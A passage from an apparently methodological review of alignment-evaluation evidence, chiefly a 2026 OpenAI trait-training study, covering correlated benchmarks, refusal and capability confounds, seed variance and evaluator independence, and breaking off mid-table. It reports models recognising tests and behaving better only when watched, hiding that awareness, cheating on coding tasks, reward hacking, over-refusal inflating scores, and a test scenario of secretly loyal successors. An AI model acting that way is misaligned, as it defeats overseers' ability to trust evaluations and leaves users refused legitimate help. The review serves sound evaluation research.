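3. Scores therefore rise on evaluations that look nothing like the training conversations.

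But the first premise also weakens the evidence from a long list of improvements. Once several evaluations that depend on the same tendency have improved, we should expect the others to improve too, so each further gain is weaker confirmation. With a correlation of 0.107 between gains, the first 10 evaluations would amount to about 5 independent ones, and the other 43 would add only about 3 more. A stronger common factor would explain the generalization better but make the additional evaluations even less informative.

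Correlated evaluations can still be useful. Psychologists routinely measure one trait with many correlated questions, because averaging the answers reduces the noise from each question. If alignment evaluations have a strong common factor, a dozen of them may be enough to show that it moved, and the gain on a new evaluation becomes easier to predict. However, adding more evaluations of the same kind won't show whether the factor is, say, honesty, capability, or a greater readiness to refuse. More evaluations of the same two models also can't separate the effect of the method from a lucky training run.

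Jagadeesh and colleagues openly accept that their training traits may overlap with the evaluations, and they treat this overlap "not merely as a caveat, but as part of the central hypothesis". They propose that alignment may be "relatively low-dimensional", so that training a structured set of broad traits improves many seemingly unrelated behaviors. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the evaluations are not truly different from the training data, because the hypothesis predicts gains on many evaluations.

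But if the team attributes the 53 results to one underlying change, it cannot also treat them as 53 separate confirmations of the method. The team calls the benchmarks "independent" because other people built them for other purposes. That protects against some shared errors in items and grading, but it does not make the gains statistically independent.

The correlation analysis is also fairly weak evidence for low dimensionality, since 72% of the variation between models lies outside the first component. Even a strong correlation across models would not show that training one behavior improves another, because developers may train many behaviors at once, as Petrova and Burden note about their own result. The OpenAI team's training experiments are better evidence on this point because the team changed the training and observed the effects. The model whose trait conversations were all about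 health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, which is hard to explain unless the behaviors have something in common.

The team could also test this hypothesis with data it already has. If the training works through the tendency that the trait evaluation measures, then after adjusting for how much room each evaluation had to improve, gains should be largest on those most correlated with the trait evaluation, such as factual accuracy and DeceptionBench. Similar gains on uncorrelated evaluations would suggest a different cause.

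## Refusal, capability and test awareness as shared causes of gains

A model can score higher on many alignment evaluations because it refuses more requests, has become more capable, or recognizes tests and behaves better in them. Any one of these changes, rather than greater honesty or better judgment, could have raised many of the OpenAI team's scores at once. If one did, 44 wins out of 53 would still be far more than chance would produce, but the model would have improved less than the scores suggest. Jagadeesh and colleagues considered refusal and test awareness as alternative explanations of their results, but examined capability only to check that it had not declined.

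### How refusing more can raise scores

A model that declines a task can't cheat on it, lie about it or help anyone do harm with it. Many alignment evaluations test for these failures, so a refusal often earns a good score whether or not it was sensible.

Wang and colleagues found an extreme case of rewarded caution in R-Judge, the benchmark that asks models whether recorded agent sessions were unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right):

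F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

A program that labels every session unsafe has a recall of 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the sessions are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 0.690, higher than that of five of the 21 models, even though it does not distinguish safe sessions from unsafe ones.

The OpenAI team's treated model did refuse more. A language model classified the responses, and on the alignment evaluations it counted 23.9% of the treated model's as refusals, against 13.2% of the baseline's. If every additional refusal had turned a score of zero into a perfect score, the average would have risen by 10.7 points, more than the mean gain of 9.1. The real effect must be smaller, since the baseline would have earned some credit on many of those items. (Plain averages over the 20 evaluations that the team lists separately are also lower, at 14.2% and 8.3%. The overall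 figures probably give more weight to evaluations with more items, or include other evaluations.)

Jagadeesh and colleagues reply that many alignment evaluations include requests a model should refuse, so some increase in refusals is appropriate. That is fair for those evaluations, but refusals also rose in everyday chat, from 1.5% to 2.7% of conversations, or 12 more per thousand. The rate is still low, but the team calls the change "a meaningful relative increase" and accepts that the training can make the model somewhat more conservative.

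### Items that neither model refused

The team's stronger reply is its comparison on items that neither model refused. Scores on those items rose in 19 of 20 evaluations, with a mean gain of 0.110, and 14 of the gains were statistically significant.

The seven trait evaluations gained 0.199 on average, and the other 13 gained 0.061. The second figure is the relevant one for a claim about broad improvement. It is still a real improvement, because 14 of the 20 evaluations gained significantly and at most seven of those are trait evaluations, so at least seven of the other 13 improved significantly.

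Refusals hardly affect the trait results. The average trait score rose by 20.1 points on all items and by 19.9 on the items that both models answered. Elsewhere their importance varies a great deal:

| Evaluation | Baseline refusals | Treated model's refusals | Gain where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impossible coding tasks** | 3.4% | 1.7% | +21.8 points |
| **Emotional reliance** | 7.0% | 40.0% | +12.6 |
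| **Medical questions** | 0.7% | 8.5% | +7.8 |
| **Deceptive tool use** | 14.5% | 30.6% | +7.2 |
| **Compliance with OpenAI's behavior rules** | 13.5% | 24.1% | +1.6 |
| **Anti-scheming** | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.2 |
| **Deception in written reasoning** | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.3 |

Refusal cannot explain the gain on impossible coding tasks, because the treated model refused fewer of them. It may explain much of the anti-scheming gain, which Jagadeesh and colleagues list among the improvements. In a related analysis, the share of misaligned responses fell from 68.0% to 39.4%. However, there was almost no gain on the items that both models answered, and refusals rose by ten points. That rise seems too small to account for the whole improvement.

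Even the restricted comparison can still be biased, because it selects items by how the models responded, and the training changed those responses. Suppose the baseline answers all 100 items in an evaluation and is equally likely to answer each one well or badly. The treated model behaves the same way, except that it refuses half the time when it would have answered badly. It gives 50 good answers, 25 bad ones and 25 refusals. On the 75 items that both models answered, it scores 67%, while the baseline still scores about 50%. The restricted comparison would show a gain of about 17 points, although the only change was in how often the model refuses.

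This happens because a language model's response to the same item varies between attempts. If both models always got the same items right and the same items wrong, dropping the refused items would remove the same failures from both scores, and the false gain would disappear.

This matters most for the emotional reliance evaluation. On the items that both models answered, the baseline was 12.6 points short of a perfect score, and the treated model scored perfectly. But the treated model also refused an additional 33% of items, easily enough to have replaced every poor answer with a refusal, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its answers improved. Excluding this evaluation lowers the mean gain on the non-trait evaluations only slightly, from 6.1 points to 5.6.

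Removing refusals can also hide real progress if the training taught the model to decline only the requests it should. A better analysis would keep all the items and have graders judge whether each refusal was appropriate. It would also include an evaluation such as OR-Bench-Hard, on which needless refusals lower the score.

### Gains in capability

Improved capability is a less obvious possible shared cause, since developers usually worry that alignment training will reduce capability. But the treated model gained 4.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests realistic software engineering. Both gains were statistically significant, though a 4.8-point gain on competition mathematics was not.

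Jagadeesh and colleagues present these results as evidence that the training did not sacrifice capability, and for these benchmarks they are good evidence. But a model that knows more medicine will probably give better health advice, and one that follows a complicated scenario more easily may be less likely to break its rules by accident. Matching the amount of training computation doesn't remove this problem, because the two models can still end up with different abilities.

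Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the general problem well known in *Safetywashing*, which both the OpenAI team and Wang and colleagues cite. They argued that many safety benchmarks partly measure general capability, so scores rise as models become more capable, and developers can present that rise as progress in safety. They recommended measuring how strongly each safety benchmark correlates with capability across models, and preferring benchmarks on which more capable models don't automatically do better.

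The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues shows that the relationship is less regular than this history might suggest. They combined two knowledge tests, GPQA and the broader exam MMLU, into one score and compared it with other results:

| Result | Correlation with knowledge | Same correlation with more models |
|---|---|---|
| **Success at multi-step retail tasks** | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
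| **Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios** | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| **Resisting jailbreaks** | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More knowledgeable models did better at the retail tasks, which do not test safety. On the two safety tests, the relationship was weaker or negative. It also shifted when the researchers added models, although those shifts could be due to chance. Even with similar knowledge scores, models from different developers differed in safety.

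The scoring rule also affected the correlation with capability. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was +0.71 when the score gave equal weight to recognizing safe and unsafe sessions, but only +0.16 when it counted safe sessions alone. On AgentHarm, incompetence can raise a model's score, because a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that answered only 30% of GPQA's questions correctly, had the best AgentHarm score among 18 models, at 0.89, while GPT-4o scored 0.47.

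Capability may therefore partly explain the OpenAI model's gains on health and factual accuracy, but it does not explain the whole pattern well. The treated model also improved on AgentHarm, where greater skill should, if anything, have lowered its score. On impossible coding tasks, a better programmer has more ways to cheat. However, the audit compares models from different developers rather than following one model as it improves. A more direct check would be to train the baseline further until it matches the treated model on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro, then compare their alignment scores again.

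The trait training itself may also have made the model more capable. A model that checks its assumptions and admits mistakes may well write better code. In that case, the capability gains would be a side effect of the training's success.

### Behaving well because it looks like a test

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, training that makes it more likely to suspect one will raise its scores on every evaluation it can recognize, without changing its behavior with real users.

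OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) explains why such good behavior may not carry over to other settings. A model that behaves well because it believes someone is monitoring it will behave well only where it believes this. In a setting with strict limits on data retention, for example, it might conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions.

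Ordinary training can make a model suspect that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model and included no alignment training. Over that stretch, the share of responses on alignment evaluations in which the model said it might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. This effect should largely cancel out in the June study, because the treated model and the baseline had the same amount of reinforcement learning. But training on the trait conversations might still teach a model to spot artificial tests of conduct, because the conversations were such tests themselves.

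Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested, though the measured rate depends on how researchers look for this suspicion. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during audits for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

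Counting only the cases where a model says it is being tested can miss most test awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for the gains only if it changes behavior, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with a single coding environment, in which one line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful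 behavior and adding awareness reduced it. It also notes that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models did worse in safety evaluations of agents than in comparable situations from real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions.

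So a model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter more than its belief that it is being tested. This suggests another way trait training could raise scores. The reward teaches a model what graders look for in a difficult situation, which could make it better at guessing what an unfamiliar evaluation is for. Its scores might then rise only because its behavior in evaluations catches up with its behavior in real use, which was already better.

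### What evaluations drawn from user traffic can rule out

Jagadeesh and colleagues address test awareness mainly with the 16 evaluations drawn from real traffic, on which the treated model gained 3.6 points on average. A real user's message gives a model little reason to suspect a test. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could confirm reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.03% of the model's turns. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also found that models continuing real conversations suspected a test about as rarely as in actual use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

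This makes it hard to attribute the gain on those 16 evaluations to test awareness. Awareness could, however, have added to the gains on the other 37. Those gains were larger on average, which fits that explanation but also fits the simpler one that the baseline had more room to improve. The team is suitably cautious, concluding that the results make an explanation based on benchmark artifacts "less plausible" but do not eliminate test awareness as a factor.

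User traffic also provides little evidence about some of the behavior that worries alignment researchers most, because few ordinary conversations give a model an opportunity for blackmail or sabotage. Conversations in which the model used tools are harder to replay, because the evaluator has to recreate what the tools would have returned. In the deployment simulation study, the largest error was for calculator hacking, a kind of reward gaming. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

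The OpenAI team also found that a second model could detect misconduct by reading the treated model's reasoning about as well as it could for the baseline, or better. This is evidence that the treated model had not learned to hide misconduct. It has less bearing on whether the model behaves well because it suspects a test, since such a model would have no misconduct to hide during the test. A more direct check would run both models with and without a line stating that the situation is a test, to see whether the treated model's advantage changes.

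### The same conversations with a different reward

The treated model differed from the baseline in both its training conversations and its reward. The OpenAI team separated the effects of the two with a control model trained on the same conversations as the treated model but rewarded for generic helpfulness. The control improved significantly on none of ten evaluations, while the treated model improved significantly on seven.

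This control makes it unlikely that the gains came from exposure to difficult conversations or from removing 5% of the standard training data. It also counts against the simplest test-awareness explanation, that encountering contrived dilemmas during training is enough to make a model suspect it is being tested and therefore behave well.

The control can't rule out effects of anything the trait reward itself teaches. Several of the traits involve caution, so the reward may have encouraged refusals along with better judgment. It may also have taught the model what graders want to see. Measuring the control model's refusal rate would help test whether refusals explain the gains, and measuring its scores on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro would help test whether capability does. If those scores rose as much as the treated model's, with no gain in alignment, capability would be an unlikely cause. If they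 did not rise, the trait reward might have made the treated model more capable, or its training run might have happened to turn out well, which could raise both capability and alignment scores.

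## Variation between training runs

If the OpenAI team retrained both models with new seeds, all 53 gains would change somewhat. Jagadeesh and colleagues calculated the paper's error bars over samples from two finished models, so the error bars indicate how much the scores would change if the team tested those models again, but don't cover the variation from retraining. Judging whether the method works requires knowing how large that variation is.

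### Where the noise comes from

An evaluation score has at least four sources of noise:

| Source | What would differ on a repeat | What reduces the noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Items** | The questions on the test | More items, paired comparison |
| **Responses** | The model's answer to the same question | More responses per item |
| **Grader** | The verdict on the same answer | Repeated grading, different graders |
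| **Training run** | The model itself | More training runs |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* uses the law of total variance to separate noise due to the choice of items from noise due to sampling responses. The variance of a model's score on a random item equals the variance, across items, of its average score on each item, plus the average variance between its responses to the same item. Response noise is often the larger part when researchers compare two similar models. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from sampling responses was about twice that from the choice of items, so response sampling accounted for about four-fifths of the total variance. Collecting ten responses per item would cut the overall standard error nearly in half. In a comparison of two training runs on 500 real software problems, the standard error from sampling responses was about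 six times that from the choice of items. Averaging 36 responses per problem would cut the overall standard error to about a quarter of its value with one response.

Grader noise is harder to average away. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model grader with the majority human judgment on 50 pairs of responses, and the two agreed about which was more helpful 75.5% of the time. If such disagreements are random, they mostly cancel out over many items, but systematic errors do not. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and at first found that one had become worse at grammar. The grader had failed correct answers because a software bug put a stray marker in front of them, and once the bug was fixed, the results showed that the model had improved.

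In reinforcement learning, small early differences between training runs can grow because the model samples its own responses and the rewards for those responses change what it samples next.

The main comparison in the OpenAI study has one training run on each side, and no statistic calculated from a single run can show how much results vary between runs.

### Why more evaluations do not help

Suppose luck in training raises or lowers all of a model's scores by the same amount, with standard deviation σ. Each gain also has noise of its own, with standard deviation τ, which is independent between evaluations and between repetitions. If researchers run n evaluations on R training runs per arm, where an arm is either the method or the baseline, then:

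variance of the mean gain = 2σ²/R + τ²/(nR)

The factor of 2 reflects random variation between training runs in both arms. The number of evaluations appears only in the second term, so adding evaluations cannot reduce the variance below 2σ²/R.

Suppose a method has no effect, with σ = 3 points and τ = 6 points. With one run per arm, the difference in luck between the two models has a standard deviation of √18, or 4.2 points. About one time in six, the treated model gains an advantage of 4.1 points or more from luck. In those cases, each evaluation has at least a 75% chance of showing a gain, so we should expect 40 or more wins out of 53. Under the sign test, which treats the evaluations as independent, the probability of that many wins would be about 1 in 7,500.

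With all the noise included, the useless method would win at least 40 evaluations about 18% of the time and at least 44 about 11% of the time. In this example, the gains on any two evaluations have a correlation of one-third, so the effective number of evaluations is about three.

The table shows the standard deviation of the mean gain, in points, under the same assumptions:

| | 10 evaluations | 53 evaluations | 1,000 evaluations |
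|---|---|---|---|
| **1 run per arm** | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| **3 runs per arm** | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **10 runs per arm** | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Ten evaluations with three runs per arm measure the average effect more precisely than a thousand evaluations with one.

The size of the OpenAI team's mean gain is better evidence here than the win count. In this example, a useless method would show a mean gain of 9.1 points or more only about 2% of the time. A mean gain of 9.1 points from one run per arm is statistically significant if σ is known to be below about 3.3 points. The true σ for these models could well be lower, because training luck rarely moves every score together. The part of that luck that affects only some evaluations belongs in τ and largely averages out over the 53 evaluations. But σ cannot be estimated from one run per arm.

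### How much scores have varied in practice

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing ways to choose training data before they checked how much the training seed mattered. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and tested each model on the same 1,000 items:

| Training seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|
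| **42** | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| **43** | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| **44** | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

Average scores varied between training runs, with a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Every measured effect of data or training recipe was smaller than that range, and this check invalidated five conclusions that had already been written down. The usual margin of error for a test with 1,000 items would have been only ±3.4 points.

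The results also look more like an occasional bad run, in which logic and instruction following failed together, than like small, steady variation between runs. When chance affects several evaluations together in this way, it can produce many wins or losses at once.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos could still establish one effect on accuracy. Including a certain second phase of training changed accuracy by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008). That is less than the range between seeds, but they estimated it from 15 separately trained models. Seed noise limits what a single comparison can show, but researchers can detect effects smaller than the noise by repeating the training runs.

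Safety scores vary between runs too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models. They pretrained models on 25 datasets, using three seeds for each, then gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds. The dataset explained 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse harmful requests, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the dataset runs from 12% to 70%), but about half of the variation seems to have come from chance.

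Fixing the seed did not make training repeatable, either. Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed and compared which requests the new and original models refused. The two agreed barely more than the original did with a model trained from a different seed. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations can be enough to produce a different model.

The OpenAI study avoids part of this problem because the treated model and the baseline started from the same model, so they shared any random variation from pretraining. Their later training still varied separately, and that variation could be larger than in the small models, whose safety training did not include reinforcement learning.

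A single-seed comparison can look decisive if the only noise considered is the choice of test items. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses meant to keep a model safe after someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. Most of its main experiments used three seeds, but those comparing defenses for publicly released models used only one, to save computation. After 20 passes through the harmful data, a model with an older defense, RepNoise, gave harmful answers to 15.7% of 699 test prompts, compared with 27.5% for a model with the paper's own defense, BECON. The difference is more than five standard errors if they account only for the choice of prompts.

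However, RepNoise's rate rose from 16.3% after 10 passes to 43.4% after 50. With a rise that steep, a run that deteriorates slightly sooner could reverse the ranking, so Nguyen and colleagues would need more seeds to tell which defense is better at 20 passes.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports 602 experimental runs, with five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The standard deviation of the effects was often larger than their mean, so the study used the share of runs in which training reduced misalignment as its main measure. This measure counts wins across training runs instead of evaluations, so one lucky run can add only one win.

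### Effects much larger than the noise

Some effects are so large that run-to-run variation hardly matters. None of the base model's 1,000 reasoning texts was in Greek, but after the Greek training, every model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained reasoned in Greek at least 97% of the time. The three seeds that differed in accuracy also produced reasoning of similar length, between 132 and 152 words. A noisy accuracy score does not imply a noisy honesty score, so evaluators need to measure run-to-run variation separately for each kind of behavior.

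Run-to-run variation is also unlikely to explain some large gains in alignment research. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model that had received no safety training. They trained twelve versions, using four sets of written principles, each based on a different ethical outlook, and three selections of training examples for each set. The original model gave harmful responses to 92.1% of test requests, compared with between 4.4% and 35.8% for the trained models. Even if the run-to-run standard deviation were 10 points, the smallest drop, 56.3 points, would be about four times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. A lucky run is also an unlikely explanation for the overall drop because the twelve models came from separate training runs.

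### Why resampling is no substitute for retraining

Results reported over ten seeds may come from ten trained models or from one model whose responses were sampled ten times. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, sampled responses from nine existing models, using 20 seeds for each. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the most variation on two mathematics tests of 30 and 40 questions. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs per model on tests this small.

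Sampling many responses is a good way to measure a particular model, but it doesn't show whether the model came from a lucky training run. In their Greek experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same test items throughout and had each model choose its most likely next word at every step, which removes deliberate randomness from the responses. Almost all of the 7.7-point range must therefore have come from training.

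*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints increased the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. This makes it much clearer that one run was ahead, but it is still a comparison of only two runs.

Splitting the test data does not create new training runs either. Manoranjan and colleagues calculated some of their p-values by comparing methods across three equal parts of the data. There they were testing a way of prompting existing models, so variation between training runs was not an issue. They compared their fine-tuned models prompt by prompt, and nearly all the differences had p-values below 0.001. Those tests show that the models differ on such prompts, but not that another round of fine-tuning would give the same result.

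### Counting five responses as five prompts

Resampling can also make the evidence about a single model look too strong. Del Pinal and colleagues collected five responses from each model to each of 240 prompts, and their significance tests treat these as 1,200 independent observations per model. But a model that gives a harmful answer to a prompt once is more likely to do so again, so five responses to the same prompt carry less information than responses to five different prompts.

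This affects some of the paper's comparisons between ethical outlooks. Among the models trained only on examples about harassment, the one based on consequentialism gave harmful responses 18.5% of the time. The next safest, based on virtue ethics, did so 22.0% of the time, and the paper calls the consequentialist model significantly safer.

If the five responses to a prompt have correlation r, then 1,200 responses are worth about 1,200/(1 + 4r) independent ones. This is the same formula as for the effective number of evaluations, with groups of five. The p-value depends heavily on r:

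| Correlation between responses to one prompt | Independent observations per model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 240 | 0.40 |

The true correlation is probably between 0 and 1, but a correlation of 0.04 would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05. A paired test could recover some of the lost precision, since both models responded to the same prompts. The error bars in the same figures avoid the problem because Del Pinal and colleagues calculated them by resampling whole prompts.

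Even a perfect test over prompts would compare only one consequentialist model with one virtue-ethics model. Concluding that one set of principles produces safer models would require training several models on each set. The drop from 92.1% is large enough to hold up against both objections, but the differences behind the finer rankings may not be.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the true gain, Δ, relative to the run-to-run standard deviation, σ. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gain must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the two arms. With R runs per arm, that standard error is √(2σ²/R), which gives:

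R ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same calculation with a 90% chance of detection, which raises the constant from 16 to 21. With their σ of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 runs per arm to detect a 6.3-point effect and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect.

The formula assumes that σ is known. When researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need slightly more:

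| True gain | Runs per arm if σ is known | Runs per arm if σ is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Half of σ | 63 | 64 |
| Equal to σ | 16 | 17 |
| Twice σ | 4 | 6 |
| Three times σ | 2 | 4 |

Here σ refers to whichever score the claim is about. If the average over 53 evaluations has a σ of 3 points, four runs per arm would be enough to detect a true mean gain of 9.1 points. Detecting a 3-point gain on one evaluation with the same σ would take 17 runs per arm.

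Four runs per arm is also a reasonable minimum because three are too few for a test based only on ranking to give a low p-value. With three treated and three baseline models, the six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every treated model beats every baseline model, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four per arm, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. A ranking test is useful here because variation between training runs may not follow a bell curve, as the Greek results suggest.

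Estimates of σ from a few runs are very rough. For the three Greek runs, the 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points. With ten runs, the interval would be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

### The cost of repeating training

The obvious objection to requiring many runs is that training is expensive. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford the 11 runs per arm that their largest effect required. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used only one seed for its 70-billion-parameter models because of the computation involved. At the largest companies, a single reinforcement learning run can cost far more than all the evaluations that follow it. A rule requiring dozens of runs would prevent anyone from publishing evidence about the most capable models.

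Compute is much less of an obstacle to repeated training runs when models are small. Del Pinal and colleagues estimate that reproducing all of their trained models would take a few hours on one GPU, so training each with several seeds would have taken little compute. For large models, researchers can repeat the experiment at a smaller scale, though run-to-run variation may not be the same at both sizes.

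Researchers can also start by repeating only the baseline, since the same baseline runs can serve for every method they test. Comparing these runs shows how many of the 53 evaluations one model can win over another by luck. The OpenAI team's win count would be weak evidence for its method if two baseline models sometimes split the evaluations 44 to 9, but much stronger evidence if they never split more unevenly than 32 to 21.

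The OpenAI study also includes some replication beyond its main comparison. The health-only model and the model trained without health or science conversations both improved on most of the evaluations reported for them. Their training data differed, so they are not exact replications. But three separate runs are unlikely to have all been lucky, which is evidence against the main result coming from one exceptional treated model.

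An unlucky baseline is harder to rule out, because all three treated models were compared with the same one. If its scores happened to be 5 points too low, all three would appear to gain 5 points. With three treated runs and one baseline, the variance due to training luck is σ²(1/3 + 1), compared with 2σ² for one run per arm, so the standard deviation is only 18% lower. Adding more treated runs could never make it more than 29% lower, but three treated runs and three baselines would make it 42% lower.

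The control model rewarded for generic helpfulness came from a separate training run. If the baseline had scored unusually low by chance, the control should have beaten it too. The control did not score significantly higher, so the baseline was probably not far below what training without the trait reward normally produces, unless the control also scored low by chance.

The team trained three models with the trait reward and two without it. If the reward had no effect, the three treated models would rank above the other two by chance 1 time in 10. The large gains make luck a less likely explanation than the ranking alone suggests, but how much less likely depends on σ. Two or three more baseline runs, tested on all 53 evaluations, would give a first estimate of σ.

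## Evaluations built or chosen by the team that trained the model

More training runs would show whether the OpenAI team's method reliably raises scores on its 53 evaluations, but not whether those evaluations test the method fairly. Developers usually decide how to test their own models, and they write many of the tests themselves. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe their evaluations as "constructed independently", but an evaluation can be independent of the training in some respects and not others.

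### What "independent" can mean

At least six questions matter here, and the team answers some of them better than others:

| Question | What the team reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote the items?** | Many researchers inside and outside OpenAI, and users in the case of real traffic | How many of the 53 evaluations are internal |
| **Which model generated items?** | A language model wrote the training conversations | Which model, and whether it also wrote items for any of the 53 |
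| **Who or what graded the responses?** | Grading procedures vary, and physicians wrote the criteria for some health evaluations | The grader for each evaluation, and the one that set rewards in training |
| **Who defined good behavior?** | Outside researchers for public benchmarks, OpenAI for compliance with its own rules | How many evaluations apply OpenAI's standards |
| **Who chose the suite?** | The names of some evaluations | The full list and the rule for including an evaluation |
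| **Did the choice come before the results?** | The team measured other models on a broad suite before building its training data | Whether it fixed the list of 53 in advance |

The public benchmarks are the strongest part of the suite. The team names seven on which the treated model did better, including AgentHarm, DeceptionBench and MASK, which is meant to distinguish dishonesty from ignorance. Other researchers released all seven between 2023 and 2025, so they can't have designed them to favor a method published in June 2026. For one of the seven, EvilGenie, the team used a variant of the original benchmark and doesn't describe what it changed.

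HealthBench is less separate from the training. Four of the June paper's eight authors also helped write HealthBench. Seven helped write HealthBench Professional, a later version based on clinicians' real chats, which the team used in its correlation analysis and its tests of harmful fine-tuning. This overlap doesn't make either benchmark a bad test. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and it came out a year before the study. But people who have spent a long time deciding what makes a good health answer will probably bring the same ideas to a training set. The health-only model avoids this problem because the team tested it on evaluations unrelated to health.

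The definition of good behavior matters most in evaluations of compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. A higher score means the model behaves more as OpenAI wants. A reader who thinks some of the rules are wrong would not count all of the increase as better alignment.

According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, they first measured many models on a broad set of alignment evaluations, and the results motivated them to build the trait dataset. If much of the suite already existed at that point, they had less opportunity to pick evaluations after seeing which ones improved. But they also knew what the evaluations tested when they chose the traits. They say they drew the traits from the alignment literature, which the benchmarks' designers also read, so the traits may still overlap with what the benchmarks test.

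Even a simple count of results on internal and public evaluations would help. Suppose 30 of the 53 evaluations were internal and the treated model won all of them. It would have won only 14 of the 23 public ones, and a sign test gives a 20% chance of doing at least that well by luck. If instead all nine evaluations without a gain were internal, the model would have won all 23 public ones. Both cases fit the published totals, although the gains on named public benchmarks make the first unlikely.

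### One set of training documents and two teams' tests

Two studies from early 2026 show how much results can change when a second team does the testing. Both concern *midtraining*, an extra stage between general training on text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The idea is that reading many stories about well-behaved AI systems may lead a model to expect AI systems, including itself, to behave well.

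In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the text about AI in their training data. To test the models, the team had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

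The team generated the training documents from the test's own questions. For the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, other language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents per question, in which an AI in a similar situation picks the aligned action. The team generated none from the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

On the article questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on text about aligned AI. On the textbook questions, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The second drop is almost as large as the first, so the model had not just memorized particular scenarios. Still, Claude wrote both sets of questions, and both use a two-option format and draw on AI safety writing.

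In March, OpenAI reused the data in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which compares three versions of a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One version was midtrained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on as many about misaligned AI, and the third had no midtraining. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included no safety training.

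| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
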